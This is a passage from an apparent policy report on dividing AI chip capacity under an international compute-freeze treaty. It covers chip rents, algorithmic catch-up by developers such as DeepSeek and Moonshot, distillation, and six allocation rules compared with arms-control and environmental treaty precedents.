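Higher rents can also reduce how many chips owners scrap. Suppose an H100 breaks, a repair costs $8,000, and the repaired chip would run for one more year. At a rent of $1 an hour, it would earn about $7,800 after electricity costs, so the owner scraps it. At $3 an hour, it would earn about $25,300, so the owner repairs it. The annual loss in the attrition formula therefore depends partly on how much the treaty raises rents. If negotiators measured a loss of 10% a year before a freeze and expected half the exempt chips to be gone in 6.6 years, the chips would probably last longer than they expected. A fixed end date for the exemption wouldn't depend on that forecast.

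Owners as a group could even lose chips without losing income. Suppose that in one year demand grows by half, a tenth of the chips fail, and each 1% rise in price cuts use by 1%. The rent would rise from $2 to $3.33 an hour, compared with $3 if no chips had failed, so owners would collect the same total rent with 10% fewer chips. If each 1% rise in price cut use by only 0.5%, they would collect 11% more than if no chips had failed. The leaders would have less capacity, but their customers, including many latecomers, would pay higher rents because of the shortage.

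Rents in 2026 can't show how large this effect would be under a treaty. They rose while factories were still delivering new chips, so growing demand must explain much of the increase. A treaty that also banned large training runs would reduce demand, and so would a slump in AI spending. H100 rents were low as recently as October 2025, so they could fall again. But even at that month's $1.70 an hour, an H100 earned about 15 times the cost of its electricity, so an owner who couldn't buy a better chip would have had good reason to keep it running.

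## Catching up with fewer chips

If old chips stay useful for many years, any advantage leaders gain from exempting them won't fade quickly. But latecomers might still catch up by getting more out of the chips they have. Better training methods and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of ability. Researchers call this algorithmic progress. If the savings were large enough, owning the most chips wouldn't matter much.

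DeepSeek, a Chinese company, is the usual example. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some tests, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and o1 about ten times as many, although the figure for o1 is speculative.

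### DeepSeek, Mistral and Moonshot

DeepSeek reported training V3, the model behind R1, on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. That was a small part of its hardware. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation.

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, later Chinese models came close to American ones that probably took far more computation to train.

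| Model | Release | Training computation (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 126.0 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4 with just over a quarter of the computation, so algorithms have clearly improved. The differences among the four newer models are smaller than the uncertainty in their scores.

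DeepSeek did less well on a harder test in 2026. CAISI, a US government testing centre, found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro model scored 46% on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, according to a comment on *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on the forum LessWrong. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released 11 weeks earlier, scored 63%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the day before V4 Pro, scored 79%.

Mistral, a French developer, said it trained Mistral Large 3, released in December 2025, on 3,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s. Running at half that speed, they would need about 164 days to match the computation used to train GPT-4 with 16-bit arithmetic, or 82 days with faster 8-bit arithmetic. Mistral mainly compared the model with other open models, so we can't tell from its published results how far it trailed the best closed ones. In 2025 Mistral also announced a data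 center with 18,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, equivalent to roughly 45,000 H100s, or less than 1% of the computing power Google owned at the end of that year.

Moonshot, another Chinese company, came closest to the leaders when it released Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to Chen (2026), in *China’s Moonshot unveils world’s largest open AI model*, the testing company Vals AI ranked K3 second overall, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, rated it about level with the three-month-old GPT-5.5. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth, whereas nobody had used R1 for economically valuable work.

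A latecomer can match a leader's model and still lack the chips to serve nearly as many customers. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers within 48 hours because it was short of GPUs, according to Asianet Newsable's *China's Moonshot Reportedly Seeks Access To More NVDA Blackwell Chips*.

### Which chips trained Kimi K3

K3 is good evidence for catching up through algorithms only if Moonshot trained it on modest hardware, and the US government says it didn't. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s, advanced Nvidia chips that US rules ban from being sold to Chinese companies. He said Moonshot had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan 2026, *White House*).

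Moonshot and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that the United States should embrace Chinese AI rather than ban it.

Asianet Newsable, citing The Information, gives a somewhat different account, though both could be true. It says that Moonshot trained K3 partly on Blackwell chips from at least two Chinese cloud companies, because no single company had enough, and that Moonshot's engineers improved the connections between the separate data centers.

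In November, Bloomberg reported on documents for another deal, in which Moonshot rented 32 B300 servers in the Chinese city of Qingyang for $64.8 million. Moonshot disputes the documents and denies any business relationship with the servers' owner (Stan, 2026, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*). At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover about 640 H100-equivalents. Moonshot allegedly signed it in August, after K3 came out, so the deal can't explain how the company trained K3.

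Ryan Fedasiuk, an American policy researcher who supports tighter controls, told Hindustan Times about a former OpenAI researcher's finding that Chinese developers trained nearly all their leading models on advanced chips. Fedasiuk said China denies that anyone is smuggling chips or that its developers depend on foreign computing. If he is right, Chinese developers kept up partly by getting the same chips as the leaders. A treaty with chip registers and inspections would make that much harder.

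### How far behind open models were in 2026

DeepSeek and Moonshot release open models, as Mistral did with Large 3, so the lag of open models is a fair guide to how far such developers trail the leaders. Epoch AI found in May that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap averaged eight index points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven.

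The measured lag depends heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models* uses 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, deliberately or by accident. The private results could exaggerate the lag a little, because testers often run open models through outside companies that sometimes set them up badly. On both kinds of test, the lag was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

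Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Moonshot released K3 only ten weeks later. Despite K3's general test results, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* still put open models six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October.

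As scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, these figures measure how long ago the leaders had models as good as the latecomers' present ones. They don't predict how long latecomers will take to match the leaders' present models, which depends on how many chips the latecomers can get.

### Why better algorithms don't close the gap by themselves

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) separates two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect lets more developers afford a given capability. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect lets every developer, including the one with the most chips, build a better model with the same resources. The leader therefore usually reaches each new capability first, and others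 reach it later.

Suppose a leader can put ten times as much computation into a model as a latecomer, and a treaty freezes both their chip stocks. If algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of *r* each year, the latecomer reaches the leader's present level after ln(10) ÷ ln(*r*) years.

| Yearly efficiency gain (*r*) | Years to reach the leader's present level |
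|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 |
| 3 times | 2.1 |
| 6 times | 1.3 |
| 16 times | 0.8 |
| 60 times | 0.6 |

If the leader uses the same improvements, it can still train a model with ten times the latecomer's computation when the latecomer reaches the leader's old level. Faster progress shortens the lag in years but doesn't change the tenfold gap in computing power.

A freeze would also make the latecomer wait longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computation behind notable models has grown by a factor of about 4.1 a year. If both developers kept growing at that rate and algorithms improved threefold each year, the latecomer would reach the leader's present level in about 11 months. With both chip stocks frozen, it would take 25 months, though the leader would also advance more slowly.

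### How fast algorithms improve

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) found that algorithmic efficiency grew about three times a year, or about 20,000 times over nine years. In 2025, Amodei guessed about four times a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Other estimates range from 1.1 to 300 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50.

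The range is wide partly because developers often don't disclose how much computation they used, so some trend lines are based on only a few models. Most estimates also leave out much of the progress in post-training, when developers teach a trained model to reason or follow instructions.

The estimates also depend on statistical assumptions. Some studies assume that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill objected that some developers have better ones than others, and that correcting for this could lower the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of its original value. Developers can also tune newer models to the tests, which makes progress look faster than it is.

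Higher estimates often measure how fast developers can match an ability that others have already demonstrated. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses its highest estimate in the title, but the median of its trend lines is 16 times a year. It forecasts about 20 times over the next year, with an 80% interval from two to 200. Catching up should be faster than advancing the frontier, because a follower can skip some failed experiments and may learn from the leader's model. These advantages end once the follower catches up.

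### Gains that appear only at large scale

Some algorithms save more when a developer uses more computation. To measure this, Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the LSTM, the older design it largely replaced. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

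They also removed newer features from the transformer to see what each had contributed. Most had cut the computation needed by less than a factor of two, and the savings hardly changed with scale. Combining all the improvements they tested cut the computation by a factor of 7.9, less than the 21.7 obtained by multiplying the separate savings.

They extended these trends to the largest models of 2023. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with many chips more than those with few.

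They estimate that, at small scales, all improvements between 2012 and 2023 reduced the computation needed by a factor of less than 100. That is an efficiency gain of at most about 1.5 times a year, half the rate Ho and colleagues found. At that pace, a tenfold gain takes five and a half years.

This evidence is limited because, as Epoch AI notes, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations, so conclusions about 10²³ require a very long extrapolation. The experiments also largely leave out better data, which may explain much of the recent progress. DeepSeek and Moonshot already train with more than 10²⁴ operations and probably get most of the gains from scale, so the finding is more discouraging for smaller developers. It also suggests that a freeze would slow algorithmic progress for everyone, because part of the measured progress came from using ever more chips.

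### Finding better algorithms takes chips

Developers have to test new ideas, often at large scale, before they risk a big training run on them. *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that AI companies spend most of their computing budget on experiments. This is true even of MiniMax and Zhipu AI, two Chinese developers with far less computing power than the American leaders. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the two combined.

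A shortage of chips can encourage efficiency. DeepSeek has invented several ways to save computation. A developer with smaller training runs also loses less when a risky idea fails. But Google and OpenAI, which had far more chips, developed transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models. They can also copy DeepSeek's methods from its published papers.

A large stock of chips may soon help even more. If AI models take over much of the research, the gap in ability could widen even while the gap in chips stays the same.

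### Copying from the leaders' models

Latecomers can save computation by training on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation. US companies and officials have repeatedly accused Chinese developers of doing this without permission. OpenAI warned Congress about DeepSeek in February 2026, and Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. In July, Kratsios said that Moonshot had copied Anthropic's Fable to build K3, using an internal platform that switched between access methods to avoid detection.

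Kratsios accepts distillation as a legitimate way to make smaller models but objects to doing it covertly on a large scale. If true, the accusation would make K3 weaker evidence that a latecomer can catch up independently. In April, the US State Department told its embassies that distilled models can match the originals on selected tests at a fraction of the cost but don't match their full performance, according to World Journal's *白宮指控「月之暗面」Kimi K3 違規使用Nvidia晶片*.

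Experiments with open models support part of that claim. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on R1's outputs scored 62% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 72% for R1 itself. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34%. *Keeping up with the GPTs* concludes that distillation can probably reduce the computation a latecomer needs severalfold, but not tenfold.

If distillation saves a factor of three in compute, the tenfold gap shrinks to 3.3-fold. With threefold gains each year, the latecomer then reaches the leader's present level in 1.1 years instead of 2.1. Distillation could therefore roughly halve the wait, as long as the leader keeps offering a model to copy.

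### If the leaders stop publishing

Pilz and colleagues' basic model assumes that everyone has equal access to better algorithms, but they acknowledge that leaders may keep their discoveries secret. Suppose the leader's algorithms improve threefold each year and the latecomer's only twofold. After three years, the tenfold gap has grown to 34-fold, meaning the latecomer would need 34 times its computing power to match the leader's ability. The latecomer would take 3.3 years to reach the level at which the leader started.

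Methods are hard to keep secret because researchers change jobs and a successful product shows competitors what is possible. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Several developers also released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. But working out the method and training a model can still take a competitor months, during which the leader keeps improving its own model.

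Leaders could do more damage by withholding their best models, since nobody else could then distill them. A chip freeze might encourage this, because owners short of chips would have to choose which customers to serve. Latecomers also depend on Chinese developers continuing to release open models, but Alibaba has recently moved towards closed ones.

A treaty could keep it possible to catch up through better algorithms by requiring developers to share their research, as Plan A proposes. MIRI's draft instead restricts research into better training methods, because such methods could also help somebody build superintelligence with a small, hidden cluster.

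### If a training cap holds the leaders still

Pilz and colleagues predict a different result where performance reaches a ceiling. If extra computation no longer makes a model more useful, better algorithms do little for the leader but still help everyone else catch up. A treaty that capped model capability would create a similar ceiling. In the earlier example, the latecomer would catch up after 2.1 years and stay level. The leader could still run more copies, and it might keep its customers because switching is inconvenient.

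MIRI's cap of 10²⁴ operations limits computation rather than ability, so new models could keep improving. But for a new model at the cap to match an exempt older one trained with 10²⁶ operations, algorithms would have to become 100 times as efficient. That would take 4.2 years if efficiency tripled each year, 2.6 years if it grew sixfold each year, or 1.7 years if it grew 16-fold.

The same progress would weaken the cap as a safety measure. If efficiency tripled every year, after three years a training run of 10²⁴ operations would achieve as much as 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations at the original efficiency, which is more than OpenAI used for GPT-4. Governments could lower the cap as algorithms improved, but latecomers' new models might then never match the exempt ones. If governments restricted research instead, and efficiency grew only 1.5 times a year, it would take more than 11 years before a new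 model trained at the cap could match the exempt model.

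## Six rules applied to the same holdings

Better algorithms alone don't let a latecomer overtake a leader that also uses them, so the division of chips still matters. The earlier cases are hard to compare because they involved different things, such as warheads, refrigerants and runway slots. Applying the rules to the same four invented parties makes the comparison easier. W holds 75 units of AI chip capacity, X 15, Y 8 and Z 2.

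These numbers are illustrative, but they resemble one published estimate. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. But counts by owner give China only about 5%, so X doesn't stand for China.

The table shows the holdings after five years, assuming that every party buys as many chips as its limit allows and replaces worn-out chips with equal capacity. Under the reserve rule, however, 10% of all capacity retires each year, owners may replace half of it, and Y and Z share the right to replace the other half. In the last row there is no treaty, and W's stock grows by 60% a year while the others' stocks grow by 50%.

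| Rule | Holdings of W / X / Y / Z | Total | W's share | W's lead over Z | Years until Z draws level | Parties with at least 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full exemption: all keep their present stock | 75 / 15 / 8 / 2 | 100 | 75% | 73 | Never | 2 |
| Reduced baseline: 80% credit, freed units go to Y and Z | 60 / 12 / 16.4 / 11.6 | 100 | 60% | 48 | Never | 4 |
| Discounted counting: Y's and Z's chips count half | 75 / 15 / 16 / 4 | 110 | 68% | 71 | Never | 3 |
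| Sunset clause: W and X lose a tenth of their original allowance each year to Y and Z | 37.5 / 7.5 / 30.5 / 24.5 | 100 | 37.5% | 13 | 6.1 | 3 |
| Delayed duties: Y and Z may grow to 15 each | 75 / 15 / 15 / 15 | 120 | 62.5% | 60 | Never | 4 |
| Entrants' reserve: half of retired capacity goes to Y and Z | 58 / 11.6 / 17.5 / 12.9 | 100 | 58% | 45 | 17.5 | 4 |
| No limit | 786 / 114 / 61 / 15 | 976 | 81% | 771 | Never | 4 |

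Of the six rules, only a full exemption keeps X clearly in second place. Y catches up with X under delayed duties and overtakes it under the other four. Negotiators who think only about the leader and the poorest party could therefore lose X's support, and W may not want a treaty that leaves out its nearest rival.

### Full exemption

W keeps all its chips under a full exemption, so it is most likely to join the treaty under this rule. Entrenchment does not fall below its starting level on any of the three measures. Y and Z have the most reason to refuse, and X might also refuse if it had hoped to catch up.

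Parties can exploit this rule by buying chips early, unless negotiators set the cut-off date in the past, as they did for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty's exemption eventually brought in all five recognised nuclear powers, but India still hasn't joined.

Even terms this generous may not win over today's leaders. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Trump rejected a slowdown in September because he wants the United States to stay ahead of China. Amodei, who had proposed one, conceded that a verifiable limit between the two countries may not be achievable. That same weekend, at a BRICS summit in New Delhi, Xi offered developing economies a Chinese-led network for open-source AI. States like Y and Z might prefer that to a treaty that freezes their chip holdings.

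### A reduced baseline

A reduced baseline credits each party with only part of its existing stock. At 80%, the limits start at 60, 12, 6.4 and 1.6. Y and Z then split the 20 freed units equally. W's share and its lead over Z both fall, but Z can't catch up because the new limits are fixed.

W would probably refuse unless it was very worried about AI or well paid. If the 100 units represent the roughly 33 million H100-equivalents sold by mid-2026, W gives up about 5 million, which cost some $84 billion at the recent average price. X loses only 3 units, but it ends up behind Y and barely ahead of Z.

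This rule could meet the same kind of opposition as the Kyoto Protocol. The US Senate objected even to sparing developing countries from cuts, and this rule would also give W's units to other states. W still has five times as many chips as X afterwards, because both lose the same percentage.

The lower credit weakens the incentive to buy early, since each extra unit raises the limit by only 0.8 units. But it also gives owners a reason to hide chips. If W declares all 75 units, it keeps 60. If it hides 5 and declares 70, it keeps 56 openly and 5 in secret, or 61 in total. Under a full exemption, it would gain nothing by hiding them.

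In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) suggest that on the order of a million of the 20.2 million chips produced might remain unaccounted for after investigators had traced what they could. That is about 5% of the total, more than twice Z's share in the example.

Satellites can reliably spot sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents because these sites have large cooling plants. A site with 1,000 has cooling equipment that looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and a site with 100 fits in a shipping container. But inspectors couldn't rule out a deliberately concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000.

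### Discounted counting and nuclear bombers

Under discounted counting, some chips count toward a limit at less than their full capacity. Here Y's limit stays at 8 and Z's at 2, but their chips count half, so Y may hold 16 and Z may hold 4. W and X give up nothing.

W's share falls to 68%, but its lead over Z shrinks by only 2 units. Doubling gives the most chips to the latecomer that already has the most, so Y gains 8 units, Z gains 2, and a state with no chips would gain none. W could accept this fairly easily. X might refuse because it would fall one unit behind Y, and states that wanted a firm ceiling would object to the extra 10 units.

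The United States and Russia agreed to a much bigger discount in New START, their 2010 nuclear arms treaty. The treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, but Article III counted each deployed heavy bomber as one warhead, however many it could carry. Hans Kristensen, a nuclear weapons analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, wrote at the time that each bomber could carry between 6 and 20.

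Disagreement over inspections helps explain the rule. According to Kristensen, the United States wanted to count the bombers' actual weapons, but Russia refused to open the storage bunkers at its bomber bases. The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2022), a briefing for Congress, adds that neither side kept nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day. Inspectors checking the bombers would have found none, so the negotiators needed an arbitrary number. A chip treaty could treat small sites similarly, counting every university cluster as a fixed number of chips so that inspectors wouldn't have to measure each one.

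Kristensen calculated that the rule, applied to the forces of 2010, would have left about 450 American and 860 Russian warheads uncounted. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each side could arrange its forces as it wished within the overall limits. Each side could therefore use the spare room for more warheads on missiles.

Leaders could exploit a discount on chips in the same way. Suppose a treaty counted chips in hospitals at half, and 40 of W's 75 units were in hospitals. Those 40 would count as 20 and the other 35 in full, so W could add 20 units of ordinary chips and hold 95. A discount helps latecomers catch up only if it depends on how many chips an owner has, rather than on a chip type or use that the leaders share.

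START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, is a closer precedent for counting chips at half. It counted each American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles as ten warheads, although it could carry up to 20, and each Soviet one as eight, although it could carry up to 16. The *START I Treaty* also limited this discount to 150 American and 180 Soviet bombers. If those bombers were fully loaded, the United States would have at most 1,500 uncounted warheads and the Soviet Union 1,440, so neither gained much over the other.

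Capping the number of discounted chips could make the discount more acceptable to X. If only a latecomer's first 10 units counted as half, Z could still hold 4, but Y could hold only 13 and would stay behind X.

The easiest way to cheat would be to put a leader's chips in a latecomer's name. If a company from W opened a subsidiary in Y, each of the subsidiary's chips might count as half a chip. Belfield worries about a similar "compute haven", a country that attracts computing through weak rules, but he doubts that other states would supply it with advanced chips.

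The Vanguard USA reports that the US export rule of November 2026 depends on where a company's ultimate parent is based, and a treaty could use the same test. Stopping Y from buying 16 units and renting half of them to W would be harder.

### A written sunset clause

A sunset clause ends an exemption on a fixed date or in fixed steps. In this version, W loses 7.5 units a year and X loses 1.5, while Y and Z gain 4.5 each. Entrenchment falls on all three measures, and Z catches up with W after about six years.

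X would refuse, because Z overtakes it in the third year and X is last after five years with 7.5 units, even though it started with less than an equal share. W would also resist losing half its chips. If the transfers continued, W and X would have no chips left after ten years.

A better version would take units only from parties with more than an equal share of 25 and give them only to parties with less. After five years the holdings would be 37.5, 25, 21.75 and 15.75, with X still second, and all four holdings would be equal in less than seven years. Negotiators could use shares of world population instead of equal shares, as in contraction and convergence. W might still refuse, because its lead over X would shrink from 60 units to 12.5 in five years.

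START I shows that two leaders can accept cuts on a written schedule. Before the treaty, each had more than 10,000 warheads on its long-range forces. The treaty limited each side to 9,150 after three years, 7,950 after five and 6,000 after seven, as counted under the treaty's rules. But both rivals had to meet the same limits and neither had to give its warheads to another state, whereas under the better version of the sunset clause only W would have to cut.

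W could game the clause by benefiting from the treaty in its early years and leaving before losing much. New START let either side withdraw on three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. MIRI's draft, by Scher and colleagues, would make a departing party lose much more, because that party would have to hand over or disable its covered clusters.

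A sunset clause also creates a stronger incentive to hide chips than a reduced baseline does. After five years, W has lost half the units it declared but none of those it hid.

An end date for the whole treaty would be riskier than one for the exemption alone, as in the nuclear case. New START, the nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, expired on 5 February 2026, and the Council on Foreign Relations says both countries seem ready to deploy more nuclear weapons.

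### Later duties for Y and Z

Delayed duties let Y and Z grow to 15 units each before a limit binds them. W's share falls to 62.5% and its lead over Z falls to 60 units, although W gives up no chips. Z's stock grows to 7.5 times its original size but then stops at a fifth of W's.

The Montreal Protocol's success supports this rule. Kyoto is again the cautionary example, although W might worry less under this rule because Y and Z can't grow past 15.

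X has more reason to refuse, because it would lose its lead over both of them and couldn't grow. It might demand to join the later group, as China did under the ozone treaty. If X could then grow to 30, the total would reach 135 instead of 120.

Permission to grow does little by itself. At the mid-2026 scale, Z would also need another 4.3 million H100-equivalents, costing about $73 billion, and protection from W's export controls.

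Y and Z could game the rule too. If stricter duties began at 15 units, either could stop at 14.9 and rent whatever else it needed.

### A reserve filled with retired chips

Under the entrants' reserve, W keeps every working chip but can replace only half of those that retire. After five years it has 58 units, slightly fewer than under the reduced baseline. W should find the reserve easier to accept because its holdings shrink gradually, as chips wear out.

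The result depends heavily on how fast chips retire. If 1% retired each year instead of 10%, W would still have 73.1 units after five years and Z only 3.2. At 10%, Z overtakes X in the fifth year, so X would probably refuse unless it could keep all its own replacement rights.

Owners could keep replacement rights out of the reserve by leaving old or broken chips on the register. The rule could prevent this by moving half of the rights to the reserve when a chip reaches a fixed age, but owners would then have to switch off chips that still worked.

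Heathrow's nearly empty slot pool is some reason for caution, though chips, unlike slots, wear out. Splitting the reserve among many newcomers would also do less harm than splitting an airport's slots. If 50 entrants shared the first year's 5 units at the mid-2026 scale, each would get about 33,000 H100-equivalents. These could complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about five weeks at half their peak speed.

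### Sharing access instead of chips

A treaty could let latecomers use chips without changing who owns them. For example, W could keep its 75 units but have to rent 10 to Y and 10 to Z at a fixed price. W, X, Y and Z could then use 55, 15, 18 and 12 units. That is slightly better for Y and Z than the reduced baseline, and W receives the rent. X loses nothing, though Y can use slightly more than X can.

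The tenants would still depend on W for computing power. Abecassis and colleagues accept that a group of countries could start by renting it, but warn that renting creates serious vulnerabilities over time. They also warn that a country relying on foreign AI systems could have its data copied or its service cut off.

W's government could also interfere with chips in other countries. Fedasiuk says in the Hindustan Times article *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use* that the US Commerce Department considered licensing computing power in the mid-2000s, but its lawyers decided it had no authority to do so. In the November 2026 rule, the department claims that authority, even over computing power overseas.

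The rule still lets Chinese companies lease data centers in the United States, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. A treaty that promised rented capacity would have to forbid export rules that blocked access to it.

Jointly run sites would make Y and Z less dependent on W. Abecassis and colleagues want mid-sized economies to pool chips, researchers and data. Training a model costs the same however many countries use it, so partners can share that cost and then run the finished model in their own countries. Under delayed duties, W could put five times as much computing power as Y into a single training run, but only 2.5 times as much as Y and Z together.

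Existing pools would be much smaller. In the figures Abecassis and colleagues use, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025, while the United States had 1,079,000. The European Union's five planned gigafactories, due by 2027, would add far more. A freeze that took effect before they opened could leave Europe with too few chips to make pooling worthwhile, unless the freeze exempted planned sites.

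### Whether more large holders make the limit less safe

Rules that help latecomers can also give more states the means to break the treaty on a large scale. If a dangerous training run needed 10 units, two parties could attempt it under a full exemption, but all four could under the reduced baseline, delayed duties or the reserve. If each party with enough chips has a 5% chance of attempting it while the treaty lasts, and their decisions are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 10% with two parties and 19% with four. Two of the rules also increase the total number of chips.

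Koopmanschap and Barten add that enforcement costs more as more actors become able to break an agreement. But they expect monitored sites, however small, to stay under control, because inspectors can watch each chip and cut the power if they have doubts. They expect the search for hidden sites to fail first.

This gives supporters of redistribution a good reply. A fair allowance gives a state a reason to join and declare its chips, which it doesn't have to do if it stays out. If a full exemption drove Y and Z away, W and X would face two unmonitored rivals instead of two monitored ones. The reply is weaker if Y and Z would have joined anyway, for example because they feared being cut off from new chips.

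Existing proposals also set their training caps so low that a party like Z could already break them. Koopmanschap and Barten list four that would ban training runs above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. At the mid-2026 scale, Z's 2 units are 660,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 10²⁷ operations in about 18 days at half their peak speed. Giving Z 11.6 units wouldn't add another state able to break the caps, but it would cut the time Z needs to reach 10²⁷ to about three days, leaving inspectors much less time to react.

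The safety objection is therefore strongest against giving large stocks to states that have almost no chips now. For a state like Z, a larger allowance would require faster inspections or equipment that stops a prohibited run automatically.

### The same world without a limit

Without a treaty, the five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI computing capacity would rise from 71% to 80% by around the end of 2027 if it kept growing at the pace Epoch AI measured in 2024 and 2025, though it can't grow at that pace indefinitely. A freeze would stop that rise but preserve their existing lead.

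In the invented world, after five years without a limit, W has 81% of the total and leads Z by 771 units. A limit with a full exemption would reduce both W's share and its lead, but it would also leave Z with only 2 units instead of 15. A state that mainly wants computing power for its hospitals and start-ups would probably prefer no limit, while one that mainly fears W's power or a disaster caused by AI might accept the limit with the exemption.

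As with States A and B, the comparison also depends on whether latecomers would otherwise have grown faster than the leaders. Without a limit, Z would catch up with W in 12.6 years if it could double its stock every year while W's grew by half. The hyperscalers' rising share suggests that latecomers as a group weren't catching up, but a well-funded newcomer such as xAI can still grow very quickly. A freeze in 2023, when xAI was founded, would have prevented its growth.
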